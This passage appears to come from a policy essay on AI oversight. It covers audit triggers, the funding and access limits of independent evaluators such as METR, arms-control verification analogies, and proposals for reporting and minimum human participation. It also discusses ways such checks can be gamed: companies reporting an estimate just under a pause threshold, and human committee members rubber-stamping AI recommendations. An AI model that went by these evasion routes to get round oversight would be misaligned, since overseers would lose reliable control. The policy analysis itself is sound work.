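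The two-stage response follows the cost-loss rule. A second test costs little, so a 37% chance of a real problem easily justifies it. Cutting caseloads requires stronger evidence because it means hiring staff or making claimants wait. If failing the test brought bad publicity or a fine, managers might warn their staff about it, so the auditor would need to keep its timing and content secret.

Independent outsiders who can read the warning signs are harder to find for an AI company. Arms inspectors could sometimes use physical measurements. One treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who describe this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that AI has no comparable method that all experts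 accept. Funding is also a problem. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes METR's complaint that independent evaluators are "woefully under-resourced". METR did raise commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it depends on companies for access, and Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's assessment.

Several existing proposals would give governments more of this information or tie it to action:

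- In March 2025 METR advised the US government to prepare rules that would require reporting and outside oversight above some scale of training or deployment, and stronger security above some level of capability. It also wanted the government to measure how far AI companies and other critical industries rely on AI.
- OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up its own development.
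- Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain METR's unredacted report.
- Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum levels of human participation in areas such as democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure.

On the nine-member committee, a rule that every decisive coalition must include at least three people would allow at most two AI members, because three would need only two human votes for a majority. The rule is easy to check, but a committee whose human members always approved the AI's recommendations would still satisfy it, so the committee would also need to be tested with planted mistakes to see whether people catch them.

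Requiring a human vote could also do harm where AI makes better decisions than people, as it may in some areas of medicine. The competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would push companies and countries to evade the rule. Limiting the rule to decisions that are hard to reverse would reduce the harm, but it would leave out the many small decisions handed to AI that Boudreaux worries about.

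False alarms are a stronger objection to triggers for AI companies than for the benefits offices. Pausing research because of one uncertain estimate could waste a lot of money, and a company that must pause at 2 has a strong incentive to report 1.97. Adding a lower trigger with a cheaper response would help with both problems. For example, outside evaluators could get access to more data and more staff when the estimate reached 1.5, so they would have better evidence by the time anyone had to decide whether to pause.
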